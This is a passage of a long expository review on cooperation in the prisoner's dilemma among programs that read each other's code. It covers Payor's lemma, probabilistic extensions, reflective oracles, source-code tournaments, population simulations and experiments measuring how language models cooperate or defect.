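1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So PA proves □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, PA proves □(□x → x) → x.
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves □x → x.
5. Since PA has proved □x → x, it also proves □(□x → x).
6. From steps 3 and 5, PA proves x.

This proof uses only two of the three facts about provability behind Löb's theorem. Steps 2 and 5 use *necessitation* (if PA proves x, it proves □x), and step 2 also uses *distributivity* (the rule for combining an implication with its premise). The proof does not need a specially constructed self-referential sentence.

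Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem, used the lemma in 2023 to show how a group can cooperate. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the statements that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and let E be the statement that all three do. Each agent has its own proof system, which includes PA. Here □E means that all three systems prove E. Suppose it is provable that each agent cooperates if its own system proves

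□E → E.

If all three systems prove the conditional □E → E, all three agents cooperate. So □(□E → E) → E is provable. By Payor's lemma, E is then provable, so all three agents cooperate.

A commenter on Demski's post compares this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project if enough others promise too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets funded.

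The lemma also suggests rules for two agents. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". Against FairBot, this conditional is true by FairBot's definition, so the program proves it immediately and cooperates. FairBot can prove by the same reasoning that the program cooperates, so it cooperates too.

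Payor first tried the simpler conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". FairBot cooperates only when the other program's cooperation is provable, so the simpler conditional holds only if a proof is available whenever that program cooperates. Adding "is provable" removes this requirement. But Payor then noticed that the same method could prove Löb's theorem, and wondered whether the constructions were really an alternative to it. In a later note, Payor again thought the constructions might have better foundations than Löb's approach.

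### Replacing proof with belief

According to LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, an overview of work on the subject, part of the lemma's appeal is that it might extend to probabilities where Löb's theorem does not. The probabilistic version replaces □ with B:

If the system proves B(B(x) → x) → x, then it proves x.

The proof has the same six steps. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, credits the proof to Demski. Necessitation carries over if the system assigns probability 1 to everything it proves, since 1 is above any threshold c below 1. Only step 2 needs a new justification, because the original step relied on distributivity.

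Demski's replacement is a weaker rule. If the system *proves* that x implies y, then y is at least as probable as x, so B(x) implies B(y). For example, someone who is 90 percent confident of rain must be at least 90 percent confident of rain or snow. In step 2, x implies "B(x) → x" as a matter of logic, so the second statement is at least as probable as the first. This gives

B(x) → B(B(x) → x).

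No confidence is lost, because the step moves from one belief to a weaker one instead of combining two uncertain beliefs.

The lemma also explains why pessimism isn't self-confirming for a group that follows Critch's rule. If the members were certain that they would not all cooperate, they would be certain that B(E) is false. They would then be certain that B(E) → E is true, since its "if" part is false. They would all cooperate by their rule, so their pessimism would be wrong.

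Kumar extended the result to agents with different thresholds. Suppose three agents require probabilities above 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and the inner belief in their rules uses the highest threshold, 0.95. Any statement with a probability above 0.95 satisfies all three, so the lemma applies to the group. Kumar takes this to mean that a group cooperates when the evidence for its cooperation exceeds every member's threshold.

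The thresholds matter less than that reading implies. The lemma's conclusion is that the system *proves* E, so the agents, though they act on belief, assign E probability 1, which exceeds every threshold below 1.

### Whether the rules hold

The probabilistic lemma depends on its two rules, and an agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities can easily run into paradox. The two rules are consistent on their own, but only because they allow every sentence to have probability 1, even contradictions. To prevent this, Demski suggested adding a rule that any sentence the system can refute has probability 0, along with the usual rule for adding probabilities. Demski did not show that the four rules are consistent together. Philosophers have studied similar questions. For example, *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) treats probability as a predicate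 of sentences, which makes it possible to construct self-referential sentences.

Kumar tried to settle the matter with a logic that Paul Christiano proposed in 2012, which is known to be consistent. In this logic, an agent knows its own probabilities to any desired precision. If its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. To derive Demski's rules, Kumar assumed that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it.

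Demski replied that this assumption is false. Let L be the sentence "my probability is below 1". If L had a probability below 1, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of L, so L would have probability 1. This is a contradiction, so L must have probability 1, which makes L false. A sentence can therefore have probability 1 and be neither true nor provable.

This invalidates Kumar's derivation, but it does not refute the probabilistic lemma. To derive necessitation, Kumar shows that B(x) has probability 1 and then concludes that the theory proves B(x). The sentence L shows that a sentence can have probability 1 without the theory proving it. The derivation of Demski's other rule uses the same inference.

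In a later note, Kumar called the post's framing somewhat confused and asked readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of the intuitions. In May 2026, LessWrong's overview still described the probabilistic version as something that would allow cooperation under uncertainty "if it works out".

### Agents that sometimes fail

The agents described so far always cooperate when their condition is met. A commenter on Kumar's post asked what happens if they cooperate only with high probability.

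Suppose each of three agents cooperates with probability above 0.9 when its condition is met. Each then fails with probability below 0.1, so the chance that at least one fails is below 0.3, and all three cooperate with probability above 0.7. This holds even in the worst case, where no two failures coincide. If the failures were independent, the probability would be above 0.9³, or about 0.73.

Let G be the statement "the probability that all three cooperate is above 0.7". Suppose each agent's condition is that it believes B(G) → G. If this condition is met, each agent cooperates with probability above 0.9, so G is true. The system therefore proves

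B(B(G) → G) → G,

and by the probabilistic lemma it proves G.

The guarantee weakens as groups grow, as this table shows.

| Number of agents | Each cooperates with probability above | All cooperate with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

Three agents have some guarantee whenever each one's probability is above 2/3. In the two-player dilemma used here, players who each cooperate 90 percent of the time average 3 × 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.8 points, whether or not their failures coincide. Occasional failures therefore lower their average score only slightly.

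Demski found it interesting that the method tolerates unreliable agents, but noted that its conclusion is weaker. When PA proves E, anyone who trusts PA can conclude that the agents cooperate. The system's proof of G only concerns a probability that the agents assign, so we should expect cooperation only if their probabilities are accurate.

### What belief does not replace

Each agent's condition uses belief instead of proof, but the system must still prove the lemma's premise, that each agent will cooperate if its condition is met. If Row is only 95 percent sure that Column follows such a rule, the system has not proved the premise, and step 3 fails. Necessitation does not help, because it applies to what the system has proved, not to what an agent believes.

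So the lemma covers only agents that know each other's rules for certain, or at least know a provable lower limit on how reliably each follows its rule. Their situation is still much closer to the program game than to an encounter between strangers.

The threshold FairBot is also less safe than FairBot, which never gets −1 if its proof system is sound. The threshold FairBot can get −1, but if its probabilities are accurate and its threshold is 0.9, its opponent defects in fewer than one in ten of the encounters in which it cooperates. Its average payoff in those encounters is therefore more than 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7.

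Payor's rule does not have this protection, because it tests confidence in a conditional rather than confidence that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose Row follows the rule "cooperate if B(B(E) → E)", where E is the statement that both players cooperate, and Column submits DefectBot. The system can prove that E is false. By Demski's added rule, it then proves that E has probability 0, and therefore that B(E) is false. This makes the conditional B(E) → E provable, so Row is certain of it and cooperates. Row gets −1 and DefectBot gets 3. Two players who follow this rule get 2 each, but they are not in equilibrium, since either could gain a point by submitting DefectBot.

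This does not happen when the rule uses proof. To prove □E → E against DefectBot, Row's system would have to prove that E has no proof. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Row therefore finds no proof and defects. However, an agent that knows its own probabilities can be sure that it does not believe E.

Row can limit the risk of exploitation under Payor's rule by also checking B(E), so that it cooperates only if it expects mutual cooperation. Step 2 of the lemma shows that B(E) already implies B(B(E) → E), so the original condition becomes redundant and Row cooperates exactly when B(E) is true. Two agents with this rule are in the same position as two threshold FairBots. Mutual defection is again self-consistent, so the added check removes the guarantee of cooperation that Payor's rule provides.

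### One FairBot under proof, two under belief

These two rules are the same when proof replaces belief. In March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented a "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". The post argued that this program is easier to reason about than FairBot. Using the numbered worlds that determine matches between modal agents, it reported that the proof of cooperation goes only two worlds deep, compared with four for the proof that uses Löb's theorem. In a July follow-up, the same writer found that the program was just the original FairBot.

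Let P be the statement that the Payorian FairBot cooperates, and let Q be the statement that its opponent does. By definition, P ↔ □(□P → Q). Two short arguments show that this makes P equivalent to □Q, which is FairBot's condition:

- Suppose Q is provable. Then □P → Q is provable too, because Q follows from it or from any other premise. So P is true.
- Suppose P is true. Then □P → Q is provable. P is also equivalent to a statement about provability, and when such a statement is true, PA can prove it. So P is provable, and PA can prove that it is. Combining this with □P → Q gives a proof of Q.

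The first argument also works for beliefs, because it moves from Q to a weaker statement, which is at least as probable. The second does not work in general. It combines two beliefs, and two statements that each have probability 0.9 may both be true with probability only 0.8. It also requires the agent always to be confident about its own confidence.

For a group, the equivalence between Payor's rule and FairBot's depends on Löb's theorem. Step 2 of Payor's lemma shows that belief implies trust, and Löb's theorem shows that trust implies belief, so the two are interchangeable under provability. Demski notes that the equivalence will not hold for probabilities. It fails because a person can have trust without belief, as in the example of snow in Cairo.

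The reason to use probabilities is that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. The choice between reasoning in PA and in PA+1 can decide whether two proof-based agents cooperate, and it can lead two PrudentBots to defect against each other. Demski argues that an agent who is almost sure both systems are sound should not care much which one it reasons in.

Demski also wants a procedure that works for all decisions. For each available action, the version based on Löb's theorem searches for what it can prove assuming it takes that action, then chooses the action with the best provable result. Critch's rule is much less general, because someone has to specify in advance what counts as cooperation. Demski sketched a procedure based on Payor's lemma but had not derived one for probabilities, and was not sure that the sketch generalised Critch's rule.

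A commenter on the same post argued that the target statement should be chosen carefully, because an agent that brings about whatever it believes will happen can make bad outcomes self-fulfilling as easily as good ones. The commenter called this "harmful fatalism". Two CupodBots defect against each other through an argument of this kind, in which mutual defection is the self-fulfilling outcome.

### Mutual predictors that defect

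General theories describe agents that predict each other probabilistically, but accurate prediction does not by itself produce cooperation. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) designed agents that can work out the exact probabilities of each other's actions. They showed that these agents play a Nash equilibrium, and so defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

The probabilistic approach started from matching pennies, a game in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Two deterministic programs playing this game cannot both predict each other and respond optimally. If the player who wants a match shows heads, the other shows tails, but then the first should have shown tails, and so on.

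A *reflective oracle* avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A program can query it about whether a given program, which may itself use the oracle, returns 1 with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may randomise if the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with a probability above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes half the time, so the program returns 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such queries at once.

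Their agents follow causal decision theory. Each compares its two actions by replacing its own output in a model of the world and leaving everyone else's program unchanged. The agent then constructs a coin whose probability of heads is

(value of the first action − value of the second + 1) / 2,

with all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle whether the coin lands heads with a probability above one half, and takes the first action if the answer is yes.

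In the prisoner's dilemma used here, payoffs run from −1 to 3, so one point is 1/4 on the new scale. Cooperating is one point worse than defecting whatever the opponent does. If cooperating is the first action, the coin lands heads with probability (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8, which is below one half, so the oracle must answer no. Both agents defect and get 0, even though each can predict the other perfectly.

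The agents defect because of how they compare actions, not because they predict poorly. When such an agent considers cooperating, it holds fixed both its opponent's program and the probability that the opponent cooperates. The difference p − q is therefore 0, but cooperation requires it to be greater than 1/3.

If Payor's two-program rule used a reflective oracle's beliefs in place of proof, it would cooperate with DefectBot with probability c, the threshold for confidence. The rule is to cooperate if confident of the statement "if I am confident that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Since DefectBot never cooperates, this statement is true only when the agent is not confident that it cooperates. If the agent cooperated with a probability above c, the oracle would make it confident of this, so the statement would be false and the agent would always defect. If the probability were below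 c, the statement would be true and the agent would always cooperate. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly c. With c = 0.9, the agent cooperates with DefectBot nine times in ten and its average payoff is −0.9.

Reflective oracles are imaginary devices, although *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a computer can approximate some of them, with answers that eventually settle. The paper also says that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so in a game with several equilibria, assuming a shared oracle also assumes that the players have already solved the problem of which one to play.

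### Agents that predict themselves

Agents could instead treat their own choices as evidence about others. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of this using Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to many hypotheses and update them as evidence arrives. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its surroundings, which it treats as separate from its own behaviour. An *embedded* Bayesian agent has hypotheses about whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe.

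An agent's beliefs about itself and others are then linked. If it has often seen another agent act as it does, learning that it is about to cooperate leads it to consider the other's cooperation more likely. Meulemans and colleagues mention two common sources of similarity: two AI systems may come from the same base model, or two agents may independently arrive at the same solution to a problem.

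Embedded agents choose by evidential reasoning, so each cooperates with an exact copy of itself. An agent using a reflective oracle and causal reasoning defects against its copy, although it can predict the copy just as well. Embedded agents learn about similarity from experience, so they need neither source code nor a similarity score.

The main theorem assumes that each agent gives positive probability to the universe it is really in, which is called the *grain of truth* condition. If it holds, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even while other agents are still learning. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that standard Bayesian agents who meet the condition in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium could involve cooperation or defection.

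The condition is difficult to satisfy when agents model each other. Suppose Row's hypotheses leave out the strategy that Column will use. Adding that strategy changes Row's beliefs, and therefore Row's best strategy. Column may not have considered Row's new strategy, and adding it to Column's hypotheses may change Column's best strategy. The hypotheses have to be rich enough from the start to include the agents that use them. Earlier work used reflective oracles to achieve this for standard Bayesian agents.

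Meulemans and colleagues introduce a new idealised predictor for embedded agents. It can consistently predict universes that contain agents relying on the same predictor. It starts with some probability for every computable universe, and more for those with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description can cover both. The agents therefore expect some similarity before they have observed anything.

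Embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's strategy is best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are related to those of others. Beliefs about these relationships can still be wrong. Convergence makes predictions accurate for what actually happens, but an agent that always defects never observes what would have happened if it had cooperated. Reaching an equilibrium that reflects the true relationships requires further conditions.

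The theorem about similarity shows only that the agent's initial beliefs include some dependence between its own behaviour and its surroundings. That dependence may be less than the one third that cooperation requires here, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation either.

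## Tournaments and simulated populations

The equilibrium that players reach depends on which programs they meet, and a program that does well against one set of opponents can do badly against another. Tournaments match programs that people have written against each other. In simulated populations, successful programs multiply, so each program's opponents change over time.

### Axelrod's tournaments

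Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with about a dozen strategies in the first and more than sixty in the second. Tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy never defects first, punishes defection at once, forgives, and behaves predictably enough for opponents to adapt to it.

Tit-for-tat's success depended on which other strategies entered. *A new preprint* (2025), a post about a reconstruction of the second tournament, also describes a much larger contest among more than 250 strategies. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. Most of the top fifteen were sophisticated strategies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores.

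### The 2013 tournament with visible source code

Alex Mennen ran a version on LessWrong in which each pair of entries played once, and reported the outcome in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013). The 21 entries were functions in the programming language Scheme. Each received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return an action. Defecting against a cooperator earned 3 points and mutual defection earned 1.

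The top three entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Scores in a single run depended heavily on chance. Three entries always cooperated but scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times, which changed the ranking.

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80 percent of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
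| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal probability | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal probability | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone in the original run | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent, with a trick for exploiting other simulators | 34 | 34.37 |
| Quinn | Defected against everyone except the three CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |

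The two best entries in the reruns were close to DefectBot, though only one was designed to be. Selbram's program copied its opponent's simulated action after checking that the opponent could reproduce its own code properly. Selbram meant the check to catch programs that did not meaningfully simulate their opponents, and had expected far more mutual cooperation.

Defection did well because so many opponents could not respond to it. At least seven of the 21 entries either always cooperated or chose at random, and the best reply to such programs is to defect. One entrant submitted a CooperateBot after reading the discussion beforehand and seeing that people were more interested in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting naive programs. The entrant guessed that the clever programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other.

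Another entrant, nshepperd, wrote a version of PrudentBot without the part that exploits CooperateBots, fearing that other programs would punish it for exploiting them. This was probably a mistake, since there were three CooperateBots in the tournament. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a common Scheme command, and it scored only 25. Its score is therefore weak evidence about PrudentBot's strategy.

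Only rank mattered in the contest, so an entrant could also benefit from lowering a rival's score, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma itself gains nothing from an opponent's loss. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, because Quinn hoped that any opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and lose a point.

### The 2014 tournament with simulated futures

A second tournament, in 2014, used a repeated game of exactly 100 rounds. The eleven entries could run each other from any imagined history of play, but could not read each other's code. After every entry had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the remaining entries played again, until one entry remained or the survivors tied. The organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times.

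Programs that simulated their opponents did much better here. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these three tied in the final. All three followed roughly the same rule, which was to simulate the opponent to find out whether it punishes defection, then cooperate if it does and defect if it does not. They cooperated reliably with each other. DefectBot never survived the first stage.

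Since everyone knew which round was the last, backward induction predicts defection throughout. Simulation avoids this because a player can punish a later defection before it happens. In a simple example from one participant, the program plays grim trigger, but in round 98 it also simulates what its opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100 if both kept cooperating. If the opponent would defect in either, the program defects immediately and for the rest of the game. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that plans to defect in round 100 gets at most 0 from the last three rounds, when it could have had 6. Two copies of the program do not simulate each other forever, because neither runs a simulation after round 98.

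More elaborate programs did not necessarily do better. Pip, with almost 500 dense lines of code, sorted its opponents into a long list of types but never survived the first stage. The elimination rule again rewarded beating rivals. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting shortly before the end, and beat DavidMonRoBot 300 points to 295 in the final.

The contrast with 2013 may be partly due to the working functions that the 2014 organiser supplied for running an opponent under a time limit, which entrants in 2013 had to write themselves. Neither contest was a real test of proof search. The 2014 programs had no code to prove anything about, and in 2013 no proof-based program finished near the top.

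### Eight programs in a simulated population

Duclaux and colleagues examined what happens when programs work as intended and successful ones spread. They used the same eight programs as in their study of partial transparency, but each program now knew exactly which opponent it faced. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, there were four programs that simulate their opponents, three of them taken from the 2013 tournament:

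- TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- OBot cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot cooperates if its opponent defects against DefectBot and also cooperates with either CooperateBot or EBot.

They first computed every equilibrium in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. Many of these equilibria lie in continuous ranges, which can be described by their corners, called extreme equilibria. There are 21 extreme equilibria, in three groups. Within a group, each player can use any of the listed mixtures, regardless of which one the other player uses.

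| Group | Mixtures | Extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot alone; 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DupocBot; 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot alone; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |

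DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with probability at least 1/9, because it makes defection unprofitable. Suppose a player uses CooperateBot with probability c, TitForTatBot with probability t, and otherwise DupocBot. An opponent who submits DefectBot earns 3c, because only CooperateBot cooperates with it. This must not exceed 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation, so c is at most 2/3. An opponent who submits OBot earns 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DupocBot, so 2c + 3t must not exceed 2 either. Together these limits mean that c + t is at most 8/9, which leaves at least 1/9 for DupocBot.

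Duclaux and colleagues then simulated replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting populations. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although full defection was also an equilibrium. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived. These three cooperate with one another, so each earns 2 and none displaces the others. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15 to 100 percent.

Other sets of programs gave nearly the same result. Every population reached full cooperation with seven programs and with twelve, but only 97.5 percent did with ten. The ten included DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 3 against it while DupocBot earns 0. The twelve-program set added CIMCIC, which acts like DupocBot against all eight original programs but which DupocTrollBot does not target. This second kind of conditional cooperator protected the population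 against an opponent designed to harm the first.

The eight-program results also assume that DupocBot cannot find the proofs it needs in two undecided matches, against DBot and EBot. If it can, 95.9 percent of populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting when the simulation stops.

Those populations might have recovered eventually. When almost everyone defects, a rare DupocBot scores only when it meets another DupocBot. If DupocBots make up a share x of the population, each averages 2x points per match while the defectors average 0. DupocBots therefore spread, but their advantage is tiny at first. At a share of one in a million, it is two millionths of a point.

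### Drift towards unconditional cooperators

Replicator dynamics changes the shares of existing programs but never introduces new ones, and it has no random fluctuations. A commenter on Barasz and colleagues' announcement argued that these omissions matter. In a population of FairBots, a mutant CooperateBot earns 2 like everyone else, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. DefectBots can then invade. The commenter expected such a population to end in mutual defection.

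The first part of the argument is right. If CooperateBots make up a share c of the population and the rest are FairBots, a DefectBot averages 3c, so it does better than the others once c exceeds 2/3. PrudentBots slow the drift toward CooperateBots by exploiting them, but they do not stop it permanently, because FairBots do as well as PrudentBots when there are no CooperateBots, and the PrudentBots can disappear by chance before any CooperateBots appear. A population of CliqueBots does not drift in this way, because any mutant gets at most 0 against them.

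The last part of the argument is weaker, because DefectBots hurt CooperateBots as they spread but cannot exploit FairBots. If CooperateBots have a share c of the population and FairBots a share f, each FairBot averages 2(c + f), which exceeds a DefectBot's 3c when f is more than half of c. FairBots can invade even a population made up almost entirely of DefectBots, because they do no worse than DefectBots against DefectBots and earn 2 from each other. Defection therefore lasts only if FairBots die out and do not reappear, or if something lowers their payoff relative to DefectBots.

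### When checking an opponent has a cost

Proof search and simulation take computation, so conditional cooperators probably use more of it than programs that always make the same move. Suppose that a program loses a small amount ε from its score for each level of reasoning it uses. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε because its check on DefectBot needs a second level.

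Two FairBots are then no longer in equilibrium, however small ε is, because the best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, which gets the same cooperation without losing ε. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot. If each player must choose one of these four programs without randomising, the only equilibrium is DefectBot against DefectBot.

Cooperation survives if players can randomise. With the payoffs used here, there is an equilibrium in which each player picks CooperateBot with probability ε, PrudentBot with probability ε/3, and FairBot the rest of the time. Take ε = 0.03, so that 3 percent of programs are CooperateBots, 1 percent are PrudentBots and 96 percent are FairBots:

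- A CooperateBot saves 0.03 by not checking, but it gets 3 points less than a FairBot against the 1 percent who are PrudentBots. Its expected loss is also 0.03.
- A PrudentBot pays 0.03 more than a FairBot and gains 1 extra point against the 3 percent who are CooperateBots, which is again 0.03.
- A DefectBot would average only 0.09.

Each of the three programs in the mixture averages 1.97, the same as two FairBots would get after subtracting the penalty for their checks. No other modal agent does better against this mixture. A program that exploited CooperateBot and still cooperated with FairBot would need at least two levels of reasoning, and PrudentBot gets the best possible result with two.

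In informal simulations with slightly different payoffs, however, populations moved slowly away from this equilibrium and then cycled. FairBots were the large majority most of the time. CooperateBots gradually spread because they had a lower cost, PrudentBots spread by exploiting the CooperateBots, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. When the cost was small, DefectBots remained very rare from almost every starting point.

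Subtracting ε from FairBot's payoff does make universal defection more stable. A FairBot among DefectBots then averages 2f − ε, which is positive only if FairBots make up more than ε/2 of the population, or 1.5 percent when ε = 0.03. In the simulations of Duclaux and colleagues, a rare DupocBot slowly recovered, but it would die out with even a tiny deduction from its payoff.

The optimistic results therefore hold only if conditional cooperators are reasonably common at the start and lose little payoff for the computation they use, and if something limits the number of unconditional cooperators. Duclaux and colleagues started with all eight programs present and deducted nothing from payoffs for proof searches. The pessimistic argument assumes instead that chance can remove the conditional cooperators and that mutation will not bring them back.

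### Cooperation based on the other player's motives

In most repeated interactions, players see what others do but not the code behind it. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for this situation, called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It tries to infer other players' motives from their behaviour, and it values the payoffs of players who seem to share its motives.

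With two players, it chooses the action that maximises

own payoff + b × other player's payoff,

where b is its probability that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. In the dilemma used here, cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 3, so the agent cooperates when 3b > 1, or b > 1/3. Unlike the one third in the earlier conditions for cooperation, this one measures how much weight the agent must give to the other's payoff.

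A Bayesian Reciprocator starts with b = 1/2, so it begins by cooperating. Suppose Bob is one, and he divides the remaining probability equally between a selfish type, who cares only about their own payoff, and an altruistic type, who values both payoffs equally. Bob then watches Alice's first move. If she cooperates, and Bob ignores the possibility of accidents, he can rule out the selfish type and b rises to 2/3. If she defects, b falls to 0. But if Alice defects after Bob has defected, he does not rule out that she is a reciprocator, because she may think he is selfish.

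To judge a defection correctly, Bob therefore needs to know what Alice believes about him. Tracking what Alice thinks Bob thinks Alice thinks, and so on, would soon become unmanageable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having players track the beliefs that anyone would form from the events both players saw.

A Bayesian Reciprocator that becomes sure its partner is an unconditional altruist has b = 0, so it stops cooperating. Like PrudentBot, it exploits unconditional cooperators, which should limit the drift that threatens a population of FairBots. But it identifies them slowly in private interactions, because altruists and reciprocators both begin by cooperating. It identifies them faster if it can watch them cooperate with players known to be selfish.

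The researchers tested the agent in populations of ten under the Moran process, in which types spread according to their payoffs but, unlike in replicator dynamics, a new type can also take over by luck (drift). In one set of simulations, the costs, benefits and available actions changed with every interaction, and the average benefit was five times the average cost. Against selfish and altruistic players, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings, it remained ahead of the selfish type as long as fewer than about 30 percent of actions were accidental.

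It could also sustain cooperation when no pair ever met twice, provided that enough interactions were visible to everyone, because players could then rely on reputation instead of shared history. But when players misperceived 7.5 percent or more of their observations, selfish players took over, even if every interaction was public. Misperception is especially harmful because the agents assume that everyone has seen the same events.

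In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the competitors included constant defection, constant cooperation, tit-for-tat, a more generous version of tit-for-tat, Pavlov and extortionate strategies. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, Pavlov did best when players moved simultaneously and accidents were rare, and a strategy called Forgiver did best when they took turns. Constant defection won in most other conditions. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was added, it became the most common type in nearly all conditions, and cooperation survived with shorter games, more accidents and smaller benefits than before. Constant defection still won when games were very short or accidents very frequent.

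The agent's initial beliefs gave some probability to every type in the competition, an advantage it might lack elsewhere. The selfish type was also naive, because it maximized only its payoff in the current interaction. Unlike the rational player in the model of Kreps and colleagues, it never imitated a reciprocator to profit later.

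## Experiments with language models

Most entrants in the 2013 tournament failed to write programs that made good use of an opponent's code. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can read and write programs, so researchers can now test what happens when more capable players see each other's code. The results mean little unless researchers compare them with how the same kind of model plays when it sees no code.

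### Playing without seeing any code

Most of the recent models tested defect when they play only once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels and did not name the game. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, while the other five almost always defected. Earlier studies had attributed such defection to reasoning, but two non-reasoning models, Qwen3-30B and Gemini without reasoning, defected too.

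Repeated games give a more varied picture. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly over ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds, so backward induction predicts defection throughout. Three models show how differently they behaved:

| Model | Cooperation overall | Round 1 | Round 10 |
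|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | at least 99% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro played like the rational player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who imitates a reciprocator and defects at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round, which the prospect of later rewards can't explain. Its cooperation was still conditional, since it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. Affonso suggests that training made cooperation a goal in itself for such models, but cannot rule out that they don't apply backward induction.

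The overall rates are not strictly comparable. GPT-5 Nano played against other language models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once each. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do, so some of the gap may be due to the difference in opponents.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several open models with people. Having a fixed partner made much less difference to most of the models than to people, and some models cooperated less when they had one. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent.

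### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can, in theory, sustain cooperation between selfish players:

- **Repetition.** The same models meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what happened in the last three rounds.
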